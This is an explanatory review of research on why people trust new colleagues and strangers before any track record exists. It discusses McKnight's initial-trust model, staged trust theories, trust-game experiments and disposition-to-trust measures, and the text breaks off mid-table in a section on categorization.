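# High initial trust in new working relationships: why people trust before there is a track record

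## What the paradox of high initial trust is

Initial trust is the trust people place in each other before either has seen how the other behaves. For example, a new hire needs passwords on the first morning, and two firms that have never done business must agree on who pays first. Many scholars have described trust as something people earn slowly, by building up a track record that the other person has observed first-hand. On that view, people should trust each other very little when they first meet, but experiments and surveys have often found quite a lot of initial trust.

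McKnight, Cummings and Chervany (1998), in *Initial trust formation in new organizational relationships*, called this mismatch a paradox. They contrasted two findings with the view that trust develops gradually, which was held by the sociologist Peter Blau (1964), the management scholar Dale Zand (1972) and the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna (1985). In an experiment by the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe (1995), people handed money to a stranger with no evident reason to expect any of it back. In a survey by Roderick Kramer (1994), business students with no shared history trusted each other a great deal.

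High initial trust conflicts most sharply with theories that treat trust as a calculation of costs and benefits, such as those of Oliver Williamson and James Coleman. The strangers in the experiment had no incentive to return anything, so a calculating player should have kept the money. The conflict with the gradual models is less direct, because trust can grow from a high level as well as from a low one. McKnight and his co-authors wrote that these theorists only "implicitly assume" a small beginning. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006) met a similar difficulty in their review of the field, *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*. Many of the writers they cover never spelled out how they thought trust changes over time, so the reviewers often had to infer it. Part of the paradox therefore rests on an assumption that later readers inferred from the older theories.

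### Belief, intention and behaviour

Definitions of trust vary, but Lewicki and colleagues found that they converge on two elements, a confident expectation about another party and a willingness to be vulnerable to that party. Together, these make trust the willingness to be vulnerable to someone because one expects that person to act well. Robert, Dennis and Hung (2009), in *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust*, use a definition that also requires this willingness to hold "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

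*The Meanings of Trust*, a 1996 report by McKnight and Chervany that prepared the ground for the article on the paradox, divides trust into parts that researchers can measure separately. Suppose a new colleague joins a consultant's client account and needs the client's confidential files. The consultant has a trusting belief if he or she thinks the newcomer is honest and knows how to handle such files. The consultant has a trusting intention if he or she is willing to let the newcomer work on the files alone and feels reasonably comfortable about it. Sending the password is trusting behaviour. McKnight and Chervany expect beliefs to lead to intentions and intentions to lead to behaviour, a sequence they borrow from a general psychological theory. They sort the beliefs that matter into four kinds, about the other person's benevolence, honesty, competence and predictability.

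The links do not always hold, though. The consultant may think well of the newcomer and still hold the files back because a leak would ruin the client. Or the consultant may send the password because a superior ordered it, which is not evidence of trust, since McKnight and Chervany count only voluntary dependence. They also exclude reliance on control. They argue that a supervisor who watches an employee through a video camera depends on the camera and has no trusting intention toward the employee. By the same reasoning, a consultant who checks every evening which files the newcomer opened is depending on the access log.

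This distinction matters for the paradox because one of the two findings behind it is a transfer of money and the other is a set of survey answers. Someone could be high on one and average on the other. Lewicki and colleagues complain that researchers often don't measure trust as they define it. Many studies define trust as expectation plus willingness but measure only the expectation, while experimenters who define it by expectations tend to record only cooperative moves. They cite a survey of 119 trust measures, which found that only 11 had appeared in more than one study. There is also some evidence that the distinction is real. In two efforts to build questionnaires, people's thoughts and feelings about the other party were nearly impossible to tell apart, but their intentions were distinct from both.

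### The three stages

The best-known gradual model divides the growth of trust into stages. Debra Shapiro, Blair Sheppard and Lisa Cheraskin proposed three bases of trust in 1992, and Roy Lewicki and Barbara Bunker arranged them into a sequence in 1995 and 1996. The first is calculus-based trust, which Kammerlohr and Paradice (2023), in *Interpersonal and Technology-Based Trust Research*, describe as an ongoing economic calculation that weighs what a relationship yields against the cost of maintaining or ending it. The consultant trusts the newcomer at this stage because a leak would cost the newcomer a job and a reputation, and because both gain if the project goes well. Knowledge-based trust develops once the two have worked together long enough for the consultant to predict what the newcomer will do. Even a predictable fault can help, because the consultant can plan around a colleague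 who is always half an hour late. Identification-based trust, which few working relationships reach, means that the two share aims and values so fully that either could act for the other. Many relationships, such as that between a customer and a dry cleaner, never leave the first stage and don't need to.

The evidence for the sequence is weakest for its first stage, calculus-based trust, which is supposed to describe new relationships. An early questionnaire study by Lewicki and a colleague found three distinguishable components, and people rated calculus-based trust highest for those they dealt with professionally. But when Daniel McAllister, Lewicki and Sankalp Chaturvedi (2006) studied several kinds of relationship, the items meant to capture calculus-based trust did not form a coherent measure. The researchers dropped them and kept knowledge-based and identification-based trust, along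 with a separate component for emotional attachment. McKnight and Chervany argue that trust based on the power to punish is a form of control that people have mislabelled as trust.

### Where each family of theories starts

Lewicki and colleagues sort theories of trust into four families and ask of each what level trust has at the outset. (Lewicki helped to create two of the four, which is worth bearing in mind.)

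Researchers in the behavioural family infer trust from choices, usually in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate with the other or exploit them. In their account, trust starts at zero when a player knows nothing about the other, rises as the other cooperates in return, and falls steeply when the other does not. But Robert Axelrod, one of the most influential writers in this tradition, advised players to cooperate on the first move and then copy whatever the other did. Following this advice means cooperating fully with a stranger, which looks like high initial trust by the family's own measure. Cooperative moves are also a noisy signal of trust, since people change what they do out of boredom or by mistake.

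One-dimensional models place trust and distrust at opposite ends of a single scale. They disagree about where trust starts, but most assume it starts at zero. The reviewers' example is Gareth Jones and Jennifer George (1998), who argue that at a first encounter a person usually "suspends belief that the other is not trustworthy" and behaves as if the two had similar values, because this is easier than starting from suspicion or investigating the other person. On this account, the consultant starts at zero trust but sends the files anyway, and an observer who looked only at that behavior would record high trust. Some of the disagreement between these models and the next group is therefore about what to measure.

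A second camp, which also places trust on a single scale, holds that people start with moderate to high trust. It includes the 1998 model of McKnight and his co-authors and the work of Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer on swift trust, which members of a temporary team such as a cockpit crew grant each other at once, mostly on the basis of their roles. A third camp points out that people can begin with distrust. A newcomer may have a bad reputation, or a consultant may have learned from earlier betrayals to suspect everyone. The setting can also create distrust. In Lloyd Strickland's 1958 experiment, managers came to trust a subordinate they had monitored closely less than one they had left alone, although the two were equally trustworthy. The managers had no chance to see what the closely monitored subordinate would do unwatched.

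In the two-dimensional family of models, trust and distrust are separate scales, and a person can be high or low on both. Low trust means hesitancy and little hope about the other person, while high distrust means fear and vigilance. Someone who knows nothing about a new partner should be low on each, so the consultant would feel neither confident in the newcomer nor wary of them. Lewicki, McAllister and Robert Bies proposed this model in 1998 but did not state that all relationships begin with low trust and low distrust. The reviewers think the model implies this, and add that any prior information, such as a reputation, would change the starting point.

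The staged models begin with calculation but differ on how much trust people start with. Shapiro and her co-authors write as if trust starts below zero, with people preoccupied with protecting themselves. Lewicki and Bunker's account suggests that it starts at zero or slightly above. In 1998, Denise Rousseau and colleagues proposed a variant in which calculation gradually becomes emotional attachment. They rejected the idea that early trust is a way of guarding against harm, and the reviewers place the variant's starting point near the low-trust, low-distrust corner of the two-dimensional model.

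"Zero" trust means different things in these accounts. It is the neutral midpoint of a scale from distrust to trust, but the bottom of a scale from no trust to full trust. Someone who circles the midpoint of a seven-point questionnaire is undecided on the first scale and moderately trusting on the second, so two researchers could disagree about whether the same survey answers show high initial trust.

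### The 1998 explanation

McKnight and his co-authors accepted the high trust readings as real and asked where the trust could come from if not from experience. In their model, three sources contribute to trusting beliefs, which in turn lead to trusting intentions. The first, disposition to trust, is a person's general tendency to trust others. *Trust in E-Commerce Vendors*, a later summary by McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar, divides it into faith in humanity, the assumption that people are usually upright and dependable, and trusting stance, the policy of treating people as reliable because this tends to work out better. The second, institution-based trust, is confidence that comes from the setting. It combines structural assurance (contracts, guarantees and legal protections are in place) with situational normality (everything looks as it should). The third is a pair of cognitive processes.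 Categorization is judging strangers by their group or reputation, and the illusion of control is overestimating one's power over how things turn out. In *Providers' Initial Trust on an Organization-Sponsored Sharing Platform*, Bhappu, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) applied the model to university employees lending things to coworkers they had not met. They explain that the illusion arises when a person makes a small, token attempt to test or influence the stranger and comes away more confident than the attempt warrants.

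The parts do not all affect the same thing. Faith in humanity raises the consultant's opinion of the newcomer, while a trusting stance makes the consultant readier to hand over the files without changing that opinion. The institution's role, which McKnight and Chervany's 1996 report called "system trust", is less settled. In that report, safeguards made people more willing to depend on someone but did not change their beliefs about that person. In the later summary, safeguards affected willingness both directly and through beliefs. This matters because if a confidentiality agreement only makes the consultant more willing, much of what a researcher records as trust in the newcomer is really confidence in the agreement.

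The 1998 article was a work of theory and included no original data to test it. It acknowledged that trust built this way might not last, and discussed the conditions under which it would be fragile, meaning that the level of trusting intention would be likely to change a great deal within a given period. *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals*, a later study of online vendors by McKnight, Kacmar and Choudhury, explains one part of the model. Disposition should count most when a relationship is new, because direct knowledge readily displaces the assumptions people make without it.

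Robert and colleagues argue that swift trust, which comes from matching a stranger to a category, is a different form of trust from knowledge-based trust, which comes from assessing what a person has done. If they are right, the contradiction largely disappears, because knowledge-based trust does start at nothing, as the gradual models hold, and the experiments and surveys were measuring swift trust. McKnight's model keeps a single set of beliefs and intentions throughout and changes only what they rest on, so high initial trust remains a problem for anyone who expects trust to begin low.

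## How much strangers trust each other, and by what standard that is high

McKnight and his co-authors disagree with Robert and colleagues about what high initial trust consists of, but both groups assume it is common. The 1998 article relies on two findings, one from an experiment with money and one from a survey of business students. The experimental finding has held up well, but the survey is weaker evidence than the article suggests. Neither finding establishes what level of trust should count as high.

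### The trust game

Economists call the experiment the trust game, or investment game. Two strangers, Ann and Ben, each start with $10. Ann may send Ben any part of her $10 or keep it all. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, so if she sends $5, Ben receives $15 and now has $25. Ben then decides how much, if anything, to give back. If he returns $7.50, Ann ends with $12.50 and Ben with $17.50, so both gain. If he keeps everything, Ann ends with $5. Researchers treat the amount Ann sends as a measure of trust, and the share Ben returns as a measure of trustworthiness.

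Suppose both players care only about money and each knows this about the other. Ben gains nothing by returning anything, so he will keep it all. Ann can work this out, so she sends nothing. Both go home with $10, although they could have had $20 each if Ann had sent everything and Ben had shared the result.

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed their experiment to remove the ordinary reasons for repaying. Each pair played only once, so a partner could not earn a reputation, and the players had no contract and no way to punish each other. A double-blind procedure kept each person's decisions anonymous, even from the experimenters.

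Thirty-two pairs of students took part. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary in an online handbook of experimental economics, reports that only two of the first players sent nothing and five sent all $10. The average was $5.16. This was tripled, so partners received about $15.48 on average. They gave back about $4.66, so the average sender lost 50 cents. Of the 28 partners who received more than $3, 12 returned nothing or $1, but about as many returned more than the first player had sent. People who sent $5 got $7.17 back on average, while those who sent $10 got $10.20.

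To test whether the first players had failed to foresee that many partners would keep the money, Berg and colleagues gave 28 new pairs a report of what the first 32 pairs had done. The new first players could see how often partners had returned little or nothing, but they still sent $5.36 on average. Their partners, who had read the same report, returned an average of $6.46, leaving the average sender $1.10 ahead. Andreas Ortmann and colleagues later repeated the experiment, presenting the information differently and prompting players to think strategically. FORRT's *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, an entry in a database of replications, classes their attempt as successful.

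### The average across many experiments

*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, senders gave 50% of their money to their partners, who returned 37% of what they had available to return. In a game that triples the money sent, a sender breaks even if the partner returns a third, so at 37% the sender gets back about $1.11 for every dollar sent.

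The experiments behind this average differ widely. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier working paper by Johnson and Mislin that covered 84 replications in 29 countries, cites one experiment in which people sent 31% of their money and another in which they sent 76%. The experimenters' choice of rules explained about 40% of the variation in the amounts sent. In the larger 2011 analysis, the amount sent depended on whether players were sure of being paid or only had a chance of it, and on whether the partner was real or simulated. Participants in Africa also sent less than those in North America.

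Many of these experiments used students, who may not be typical. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, ran the game online with 7,236 people in representative samples of adults in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the US. These people sent even more, 60% on average. Only 5% sent nothing, while 28% sent everything they had. People who played on a mobile platform in two experiments described in *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* sent less, 29% and 38%. A newer pooled analysis, by Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues (2025), in *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, covers 68 studies in which people played several rounds with the same partner. It pools the change between the first round and the last, so it does not replace the 2011 average for first encounters.

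### Kramer's business students

The survey evidence is much thinner. Kramer (1994), in *The Sinister Attribution Error*, set out to study distrust. Kramer suspected that newcomers to an organization feel watched and therefore tend to read ordinary slights as deliberate. In the study, 204 students on a two-year MBA programme filled in a questionnaire about the school. Some weeks later they read about eight imaginary incidents in which another student let them down, and judged how likely it was that the student had meant it personally.

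On a seven-point scale, the students' ratings averaged 5.25 for trust in other students and 3.62 for suspicion. In a footnote, Kramer called this trust "fairly high" and thought it consistent with people's tendency to favour their own group, but said it was not central to the study.

McKnight and his co-authors cited this as a finding about people who did not already know each other. But half of the students were in their second year of the programme, and Kramer did not report trust separately for the two classes. Even the first-year students were not complete strangers, since one of them wrote in an essay that their study groups spent a lot of time discussing things that had happened to them. The 5.25 is therefore best read as the level of trust in a business school where most people had some experience of each other.

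Where Kramer compared the two classes, the first-year students were warier. They felt more self-conscious around other students (3.58 against 2.96 on a seven-point scale). They were also more likely to take a slight personally when it came from a second-year student than when it came from someone in their own year, while second-year students made almost no distinction. Across the whole sample, people who took slights personally tended to trust others less. If anything, this suggests that the newest students would have been less trusting.

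The students also rated their own trustworthiness, at an average of 6.35. If they were as trustworthy as they believed, they trusted one another too little, at 5.25. Kramer attributed the gap to people overrating themselves, but the comparison also raises the question of how much trust the partners in the games deserved.

### Too much trust or too little

Sending half of one's money is a lot compared with sending nothing, which is the best choice for a selfish player if every partner will keep the money. Only two of the 32 first players in the original experiment sent nothing. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer call human trust a "scandal" for theories of rational self-interest. But many partners do return money, so someone who expects to be repaid can send it for selfish reasons. To find out whether people trust more than their own beliefs justify, researchers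 have to ask them what they expect.

Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning did this in two studies published in 2009. They used a simpler game in which the first player could either keep $5 (€7.50 in the second study) or hand over all of it. The experimenters quadrupled any money handed over, and the partner then either split it evenly or kept it all. A first player who handed over $5 ended up with $10 or nothing. Each participant estimated how many partners would split the money. Participants also said how likely a win would have to be before they would bet in a lottery with the same possible outcomes but no partner. Dunning and his co-authors give the results as follows.

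| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of repayment that players expected | 45% | 59% |
| Average chance of winning that they required in the lottery | 62% | 75% |
| Players who expected at least the chance they required | 30% | 30% |
| Players who handed over the money | 64% | 56% |
| Partners who repaid | 79% | 90% |

Only 30% of participants thought the chance of repayment was at least as high as the chance of winning they would have required to enter a lottery, but roughly twice as many trusted. That is more trust than their own expectations and caution justified. Dunning and colleagues attribute the excess to people feeling obliged to trust.

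Players were too pessimistic about their partners, so although they handed over money more often than their beliefs warranted, they did so less often than their partners' actual behaviour warranted. With 79% of partners repaying, handing over $5 brought back $7.90 on average, an expected gain of $2.90. In the second study, handing over €7.50 brought back €13.50 on average. The actual chance of repayment was higher than the average player required, so most players would have done well to trust even after allowing for their dislike of risk.

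Fetchenhauer has suggested why such pessimism persists. According to *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, Psychologie Aktuell's summary of that work, people who wrongly trust someone soon find out, but people who wrongly refuse to trust rarely learn that the other person would have been reliable. For example, a consultant who never gives a newcomer the client's files will not discover that the newcomer would have kept them safe.

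### How firm these verdicts are

The claim that people trust more than they should by their own standards has met two objections, one of which concerns the lottery. In the second study, players expected a 59% chance of repayment, and anyone who wanted only the highest average payoff would have handed over the money at any chance above 50%. The average player in that study looks too trusting only because the lottery answers showed a strong dislike of risk, so this result depends heavily on whether those answers were a good guide to what people would do.

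The other objection comes from a 2004 experiment with the opposite result. The economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser asked people how high the chance of getting $15 rather than $8 would have to be for them to give up a sure $10. On average, people required a 37% chance when a lottery decided the outcome and a 54% chance when another person's choice did. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that people dislike betrayal more than bad luck, which would make them less willing to take a risk on a person than on a lottery.

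Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, argued that the disagreement comes from how the researchers posed the question. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked people to set the conditions on which they would take part. In the 2009 studies, people were already in the game and had to say yes or no to a particular partner. To test this explanation, Fetchenhauer and Dunning had 77 students decide, as partners, whether they would repay. They then divided nearly all of them into two pools, one where 80% had chosen to repay and one where 46% had. They told each first player the true odds of repayment in his or her pool, and also offered a bet at the same odds on drawing a white ball from an urn.

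With 80 white balls out of 100, 77.5% of players took the bet, and with 46 white balls only 28.6% did. Decisions about the partner depended much less on the odds, and at 46% players were significantly more willing to hand money to a person than to bet on the urn. Because the researchers supplied the odds, mistaken or careless guesses about other people cannot explain this result. It supports the claim of excess trust for yes-or-no decisions about a specific person, which is also the kind of decision that a new colleague usually forces. It doesn't show that people would seek out such decisions if they could avoid them. (The 2011 article also puts the share who trusted in the 2009 studies at about 70%, higher than the figures in the table, but either number is far above 30%.)

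Results from larger and more varied samples are more mixed. Kovacs and colleagues asked participants how much they would expect back if they sent 5 of their 10 units. The average answer was 9 units, and partners offered to return a little over 9, so on average these players were about right rather than too pessimistic. Yet only about 44% of their decisions to send money were clearly in their own interest. In another 27%, they expected only to break even, and the remaining 29% went against their own financial interest as they saw it.

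The other finding, that people trust strangers less than they deserve, holds even less consistently across experiments and depends on the game and on who the strangers are. Only 62% of the 77 students in the 2011 experiment chose to repay, exactly the chance that the average player in the first 2009 study had required. In the original Berg experiment, the average sender lost money. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that many later studies found losses too, although Johnson and Mislin's average of 37% implies a small profit when the experimenter triples the money.

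There is some evidence that the same holds outside the laboratory. *The Right Amount of Trust* compared people's incomes with how trustworthy they believed others to be. Income was highest for people whose beliefs were close to the average trustworthiness of the population, and lower for people who trusted more or less than that. The paper attributes this to very trusting people being cheated more often and very suspicious people missing good opportunities. It estimates that either mistake can reduce income by about as much as not going to college.

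### What the measures pick up

The amount sent in a trust game has a clear zero, which survey answers lack. But some people may send money because they like to give, whether or not they expect anything back. Kovacs and colleagues therefore also had participants play the dictator game, in which one person divides 10 units with a stranger who can do nothing in return. People gave away 4.3 units on average, and 51% gave exactly half, compared with 40% who sent exactly half in the trust game. The amount a person gave in the dictator game predicted how much they sent in the trust game better than their expected return did.

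Some of the 50% average probably reflects a habit of sharing equally, which would make it a poor estimate of how reliable people think strangers are. But this doesn't mean that the trust game measures only generosity. The stranger in the dictator game started with nothing, whereas the partner in the trust game already had 10 units and so had less need of a gift. All the measured factors together also left 82% of the variation in sending unexplained.

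Trust at work could also be higher or lower than trust in the games. A newcomer who leaks a client's files can lose the job, and the consultant will see the newcomer again the next day. Berg and her co-authors deliberately removed such incentives, so trust could well be higher at work than in their game. But the stakes at work are far larger than $10. Johnson and Mislin cite an experiment in rural Bangladesh in which people trusted less as the sums grew, and lottery experiments in which larger sums made people more cautious. Work decisions are also often made jointly, and Dunning and colleagues mention a finding that people who discuss the decision in a group trust less than people who decide alone. This may matter when two firms have to agree on who pays first.

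The strangers in these games are also anonymous, unlike people at work. Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, argue that both the games and the standard survey questions measure only one kind of trust, a general readiness to rely on people one knows nothing about. (WEIRD is short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) People in some societies may trust mainly within committed relationships, and the games would then make them look distrustful. More than 68% of the studies in Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis used participants from North America or Europe, which have 17% of the world's people, so the 50% average may be too high for the rest of the world.

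Surveys have problems too. The most common question asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one can't be too careful in dealing with people. Johnson and Mislin object that respondents risk nothing by their answer, and that they may be thinking of strangers or of people they know. The answers are also only weakly related to what people do in the game. Kovacs and colleagues found a correlation of 0.13, so one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other, although they still regard this as a sign that the two measures capture something similar. In the experiments reported in *Measuring Trust*, none of ten variants of such broad questions significantly predicted trusting choices. Questions about past behaviour worked better. An index of earlier trusting behaviour had a correlation of 0.22 with the amount sent.

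A score such as Kramer's 5.25 is also hard to compare with anything else. It is above the middle of the scale, but researchers can't convert it into a probability of good behaviour, so they can't check it against what the other students did, as Fetchenhauer and Dunning could with their players' estimates. They also can't say that 5.25 is higher than the calculating theories predict, because those theories don't make predictions in points on a scale.

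Questionnaires written for established colleagues are also hard to interpret at a first meeting. Daniel McAllister's 1995 questionnaire, which later studies often borrowed from, includes an item about the other person's track record. Someone rating a new colleague on the first morning has seen no track record, so a high rating could reflect the newcomer's CV, a guess about what new hires are usually like, or politeness. Robert and colleagues took their first measurement before participants knew anything about a teammate's behaviour, so it captures initial trust. But two participants who both chose 5 may not have meant the same thing, because neither had seen the teammate do anything that the number could refer to.

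## Disposition: trusting people in general

People who rate their trust in a new colleague on the first morning have not yet seen how the colleague behaves, so their ratings may partly reflect their own character. Some people trust almost everyone until somebody lets them down, while others trust nobody without proof. In McKnight's model, this general tendency is the disposition to trust, which consists of faith in humanity and a trusting stance.

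Either faith in humanity or a trusting stance could lead the consultant to send a newcomer the client's confidential files, and the decision would look the same from the outside. A consultant with faith in humanity would send the files believing that the newcomer, like most people, is probably honest and careful, whereas a trusting stance requires no opinion of the newcomer.

If the consultant learned that one in five new hires mishandles confidential files, his or her faith in humanity would weaken, but a trusting stance could remain. Suppose that vetting a newcomer takes $500 worth of time and prevents the problem, and that a mishandled file costs $2,000. Sending the files without vetting then costs $400 on average, so it is still the better policy. Vetting would be cheaper only if more than one new hire in four mishandled files. A trusting stance is therefore close to the cost-benefit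 reasoning that high initial trust was supposed to contradict. It also only partly fits the usual definition of trust, because it makes the consultant willing to be vulnerable without raising his or her expectations of the newcomer.

### From Rotter to propensity

The psychologist Julian Rotter defined interpersonal trust in 1967 as the expectation that one can rely on the word or promise of others. In his account, people form this expectation from early experiences and apply it to people they have never met. Psychologists call this a generalized expectancy. McKnight and Chervany also trace the idea to research on faith in human nature and to Erik Erikson's "basic trust", which he thought people acquire, or fail to acquire, in the first stage of childhood.

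Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, call a person's general willingness to trust others "propensity to trust" and treat it as stable across situations. In their model, trust in a particular person depends on that person's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, and on the truster's own propensity. Before the truster knows anything about the other person, trust depends only on propensity. Propensity can still matter later, when the evidence about the person is mixed. In their example, a capable manager has been consistently kind to one employee but is not always honest with other people, and whether that employee trusts the manager depends partly on the employee's propensity. They add that propensity can't fully explain trust, because the same person trusts some people more than others.

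### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers measure disposition by asking people how far they agree with general statements, such as the 25 in Rotter's scale. One of these, "Parents usually can be relied upon to keep their promises", expresses a belief about people. Another is that people should be cautious with strangers until they have shown they deserve trust, and disagreeing with it suggests something like a trusting stance. A single score therefore mixes beliefs about people with a trusting stance. The shortened version in *Job Mobility and Subjective Well-Being among New-Generation Migrant Workers in China* also covers political cynicism and hypocrisy in society, which have little to do with trusting a new colleague.

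Rotter's scale is one of many. *Qualitative meta-analysis of propensity to trust measurement* (Patent and Searle, 2019) found 26 scales in 179 studies. Most measure whether respondents think people are basically good, but some include questions about cautiousness, how people in certain roles behave, or institutions. McKnight's model treats roles and institutions as separate sources of initial trust, so a study using a scale that covers them may attribute trust to disposition when it came from the setting. Patent and Searle also warn that researchers often build new scales from old items and so repeat their flaws.

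The scales also assume that disposition is stable, and two studies of people starting or resuming work cast some doubt on that. van der Werff, Freeney and colleagues (2019), in *A Trait-State Model of Trust Propensity*, surveyed graduates on their first day at a large accountancy firm, three months later and a year later. They separated the part of each person's score that stayed the same from the part specific to each occasion. Only 41% of the differences between people were stable. The group's average hardly changed, so individuals were moving up and down around it. (The statistical model fitted these data rather poorly, so the 41% is approximate.)

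Among 247 women returning from maternity leave, the stable share was 90%, and the average rose over the period. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ. The women were older and answered a different questionnaire, and their three surveys covered about three months instead of a year. Only 28% of the women answered the last survey. Still, the accountants' results suggest that a disposition score from someone's first week at a firm may partly reflect that week.

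### How well disposition predicts trust

In McKnight's model, disposition affects trust most at the start of a relationship. Suppose two consultants meet a newcomer they know nothing about. Any difference in how much they trust the newcomer must come from the consultants themselves or from how they see the situation. After a month they have both seen the newcomer's work, which should bring their opinions closer together.

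*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) pooled research on trust in leaders and coworkers. Across ten samples with 1,514 people, disposition to trust correlated 0.20 with trust in the other person, or 0.27 after a correction for imprecise questionnaires. The corrected correlations for the other person's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity were between 0.62 and 0.67. When the analysis held those three constant, people one standard deviation higher in disposition still trusted slightly more, by about 0.12 standard deviations.

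Most of these people presumably knew each other already. *Getting to know you*, by van der Werff and Buckley, offers the nearest workplace evidence on strangers. It followed 193 trainee accountants from their first day at a firm and asked how willing they were to rely on and confide in their fellow newcomers. The table compares its results with the pooled ones and with the weak link Kovacs and colleagues found between the standard survey question, used here to measure disposition, and the money people sent.

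| Source | Trust in whom | Correlation with disposition | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colquitt and colleagues, 5 samples | Leaders | 0.15 | 2% |
| Colquitt and colleagues, 4 samples | Coworkers | 0.28 | 8% |
| van der Werff and Buckley | Fellow trainees, first day (relying on them) | 0.23 | 5% |
| van der Werff and Buckley | Fellow trainees, first day (confiding in them) | 0.21 | 4% |
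| Kovacs and colleagues | Anonymous strangers (money sent) | 0.13 | under 2% |

All of these effects are small, and the first-day correlations are no higher than the one for coworkers in general, so they don't show that disposition matters most among strangers. The comparison is rough because the studies used different questionnaires. Studies that vary how much people know about each other are a fairer test, and they do support the prediction. Van der Werff and Buckley cite Gill and colleagues (2005), who suggested that disposition matters more when information about the other person is ambiguous, and Becerra and Gupta (2003), who found that it matters less when two people communicate often. Among the trainees, disposition predicted how much they trusted each other at the start but not how much that trust grew.

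The correlations may be weak partly because a general tendency to trust is too crude a trait. In *Trust from a Trait Perspective*, Thielmann (2015) argues that trusting a stranger depends on how a person feels about risk and loss, how trustworthy the person expects the stranger to be, and how sensitive the person is to betrayal. Thielmann links these to anxiety, the person's own trustworthiness and forgiveness. On this account, a consultant could hold back the files because he or she worries more about losses than a colleague with the same faith in humanity.

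### Judging strangers by oneself

Thielmann connects people's trustworthiness to their trust in others through social projection, which means estimating what others will do from what one would do oneself. The consultant would keep the files safe, and so concludes that the newcomer probably will too.

Thielmann and Hilbig tested whether people project their own trustworthiness onto others, using Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity, fairness and an unwillingness to exploit others. People who scored high on it expected more trustworthiness from others and also behaved more trustworthily themselves. Projection requires both results, because honest people can only project honesty if they are in fact more honest. Colquitt and colleagues cite older studies, some of them Rotter's, in which people with a high disposition to trust were more honest, offered more help and cheated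 less. But these correlations also fit another explanation, that honest people may have honest friends and expect strangers to behave like them.

Projecting one's own conduct onto others is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else, because that conduct is one observation of how people behave. Suppose someone thinks the share of people who would repay trust is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Their best estimate is then 50%. Counting themselves as one observation raises the estimate to 67% if they would repay trust and lowers it to 33% if they would not.

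This calculation also predicts the average estimate of a whole group. In the first of Fetchenhauer and Dunning's 2009 studies, 79% of partners repaid. If the first players were equally trustworthy and all reasoned this way, their average estimate would have been about 60%, but it was 45%. In the second study, where 90% repaid, the prediction is 63% and the actual average was 59%. Projection can therefore produce a fairly optimistic average in a mostly honest group, but the players in the first study were more pessimistic than even this cautious version of projection predicts.

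### Differences between people and the average

Even a strong correlation between disposition and initial trust would not explain why initial trust is high. The relationship that these studies estimate has the form

initial trust = a + b × disposition + other influences,

where b is the difference that one extra point of disposition makes and a is a constant that applies to everyone. Correlations depend on b and on how much people differ. They do not depend on a. If every trainee had rated fellow newcomers two points lower, the correlation with disposition would still have been 0.23, but nobody would have described the trainees' trust as high. The average level of trust is a plus b times the average disposition (if the other influences cancel out). To explain high initial trust by disposition, one also has to know that the average person's disposition is favourable, and favourable enough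 to produce the trust that researchers observe.

There are reasons to expect people to be fairly trusting on average. If most people have had mostly good experiences with others, Rotter's theory implies that they will expect good conduct from strangers. High initial trust would then be less of a problem for the gradual models, because it would still have grown with experience, though with other people. Projection is another reason. Most partners in several of the games repaid, and if people project their own conduct onto others, most would expect others to repay too.

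The measurements suggest only a moderate disposition to trust, though. On their first day, the accountants in the 2019 study averaged about 4.2 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is the middle. The first players in the 2009 studies were not especially optimistic either. Most scales measure beliefs about human nature, so they provide little information about how many people follow a trusting stance, which could raise trusting intentions even where beliefs are lukewarm.

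Mayer and colleagues expect people from different cultures to differ in their propensity to trust, so comparing countries could help show whether disposition explains the level of initial trust. If it does, new colleagues should trust each other more in countries where people are generally more trusting. To test this, researchers need a questionnaire that works the same way in every country. Tan, Schoorman and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a psychometrically sound and culturally invariant measure of propensity to trust* that no earlier scale had met this requirement.

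They developed a five-item scale with data from 2,786 working adults in 30 countries. They grouped the countries into six cultural clusters and found strong evidence that the items were related to disposition about equally strongly in each cluster, which allows researchers to compare correlations across clusters. Comparing averages also requires that people with the same disposition give the same answers whatever their culture. Tan and colleagues found that this held when they sorted nine of the countries into "tight" cultures, which have strong social norms, and "loose" ones.

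Researchers can therefore compare average disposition to trust between those two groups with some confidence, but have less basis for ranking all 30 countries. Even a sound ranking would show only which countries are more trusting than others. To find out whether average trust is high in itself, researchers would have to ask people in enough countries a question like the one Fetchenhauer and Dunning asked their players about how many partners would repay.

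## Categories and roles: trusting a stranger as one of a kind

A general tendency to trust people cannot explain why someone trusts one stranger more than another. Suppose two newcomers join the consultant's project, one from another office of the same firm and the other on loan from a competitor. The consultant will probably send the client's files to the colleague from the other office first. The consultant knows only which firm each newcomer belongs to, so the difference comes from categorization.

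### From a cue to a belief

The 1998 model has three categorization processes. Each begins with a fact about the stranger that the truster can learn without seeing the stranger work.

| Process | Cue | Inference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit grouping | The stranger belongs to the truster's own group | We share goals and values, so this person means well | The newcomer works for the same firm |
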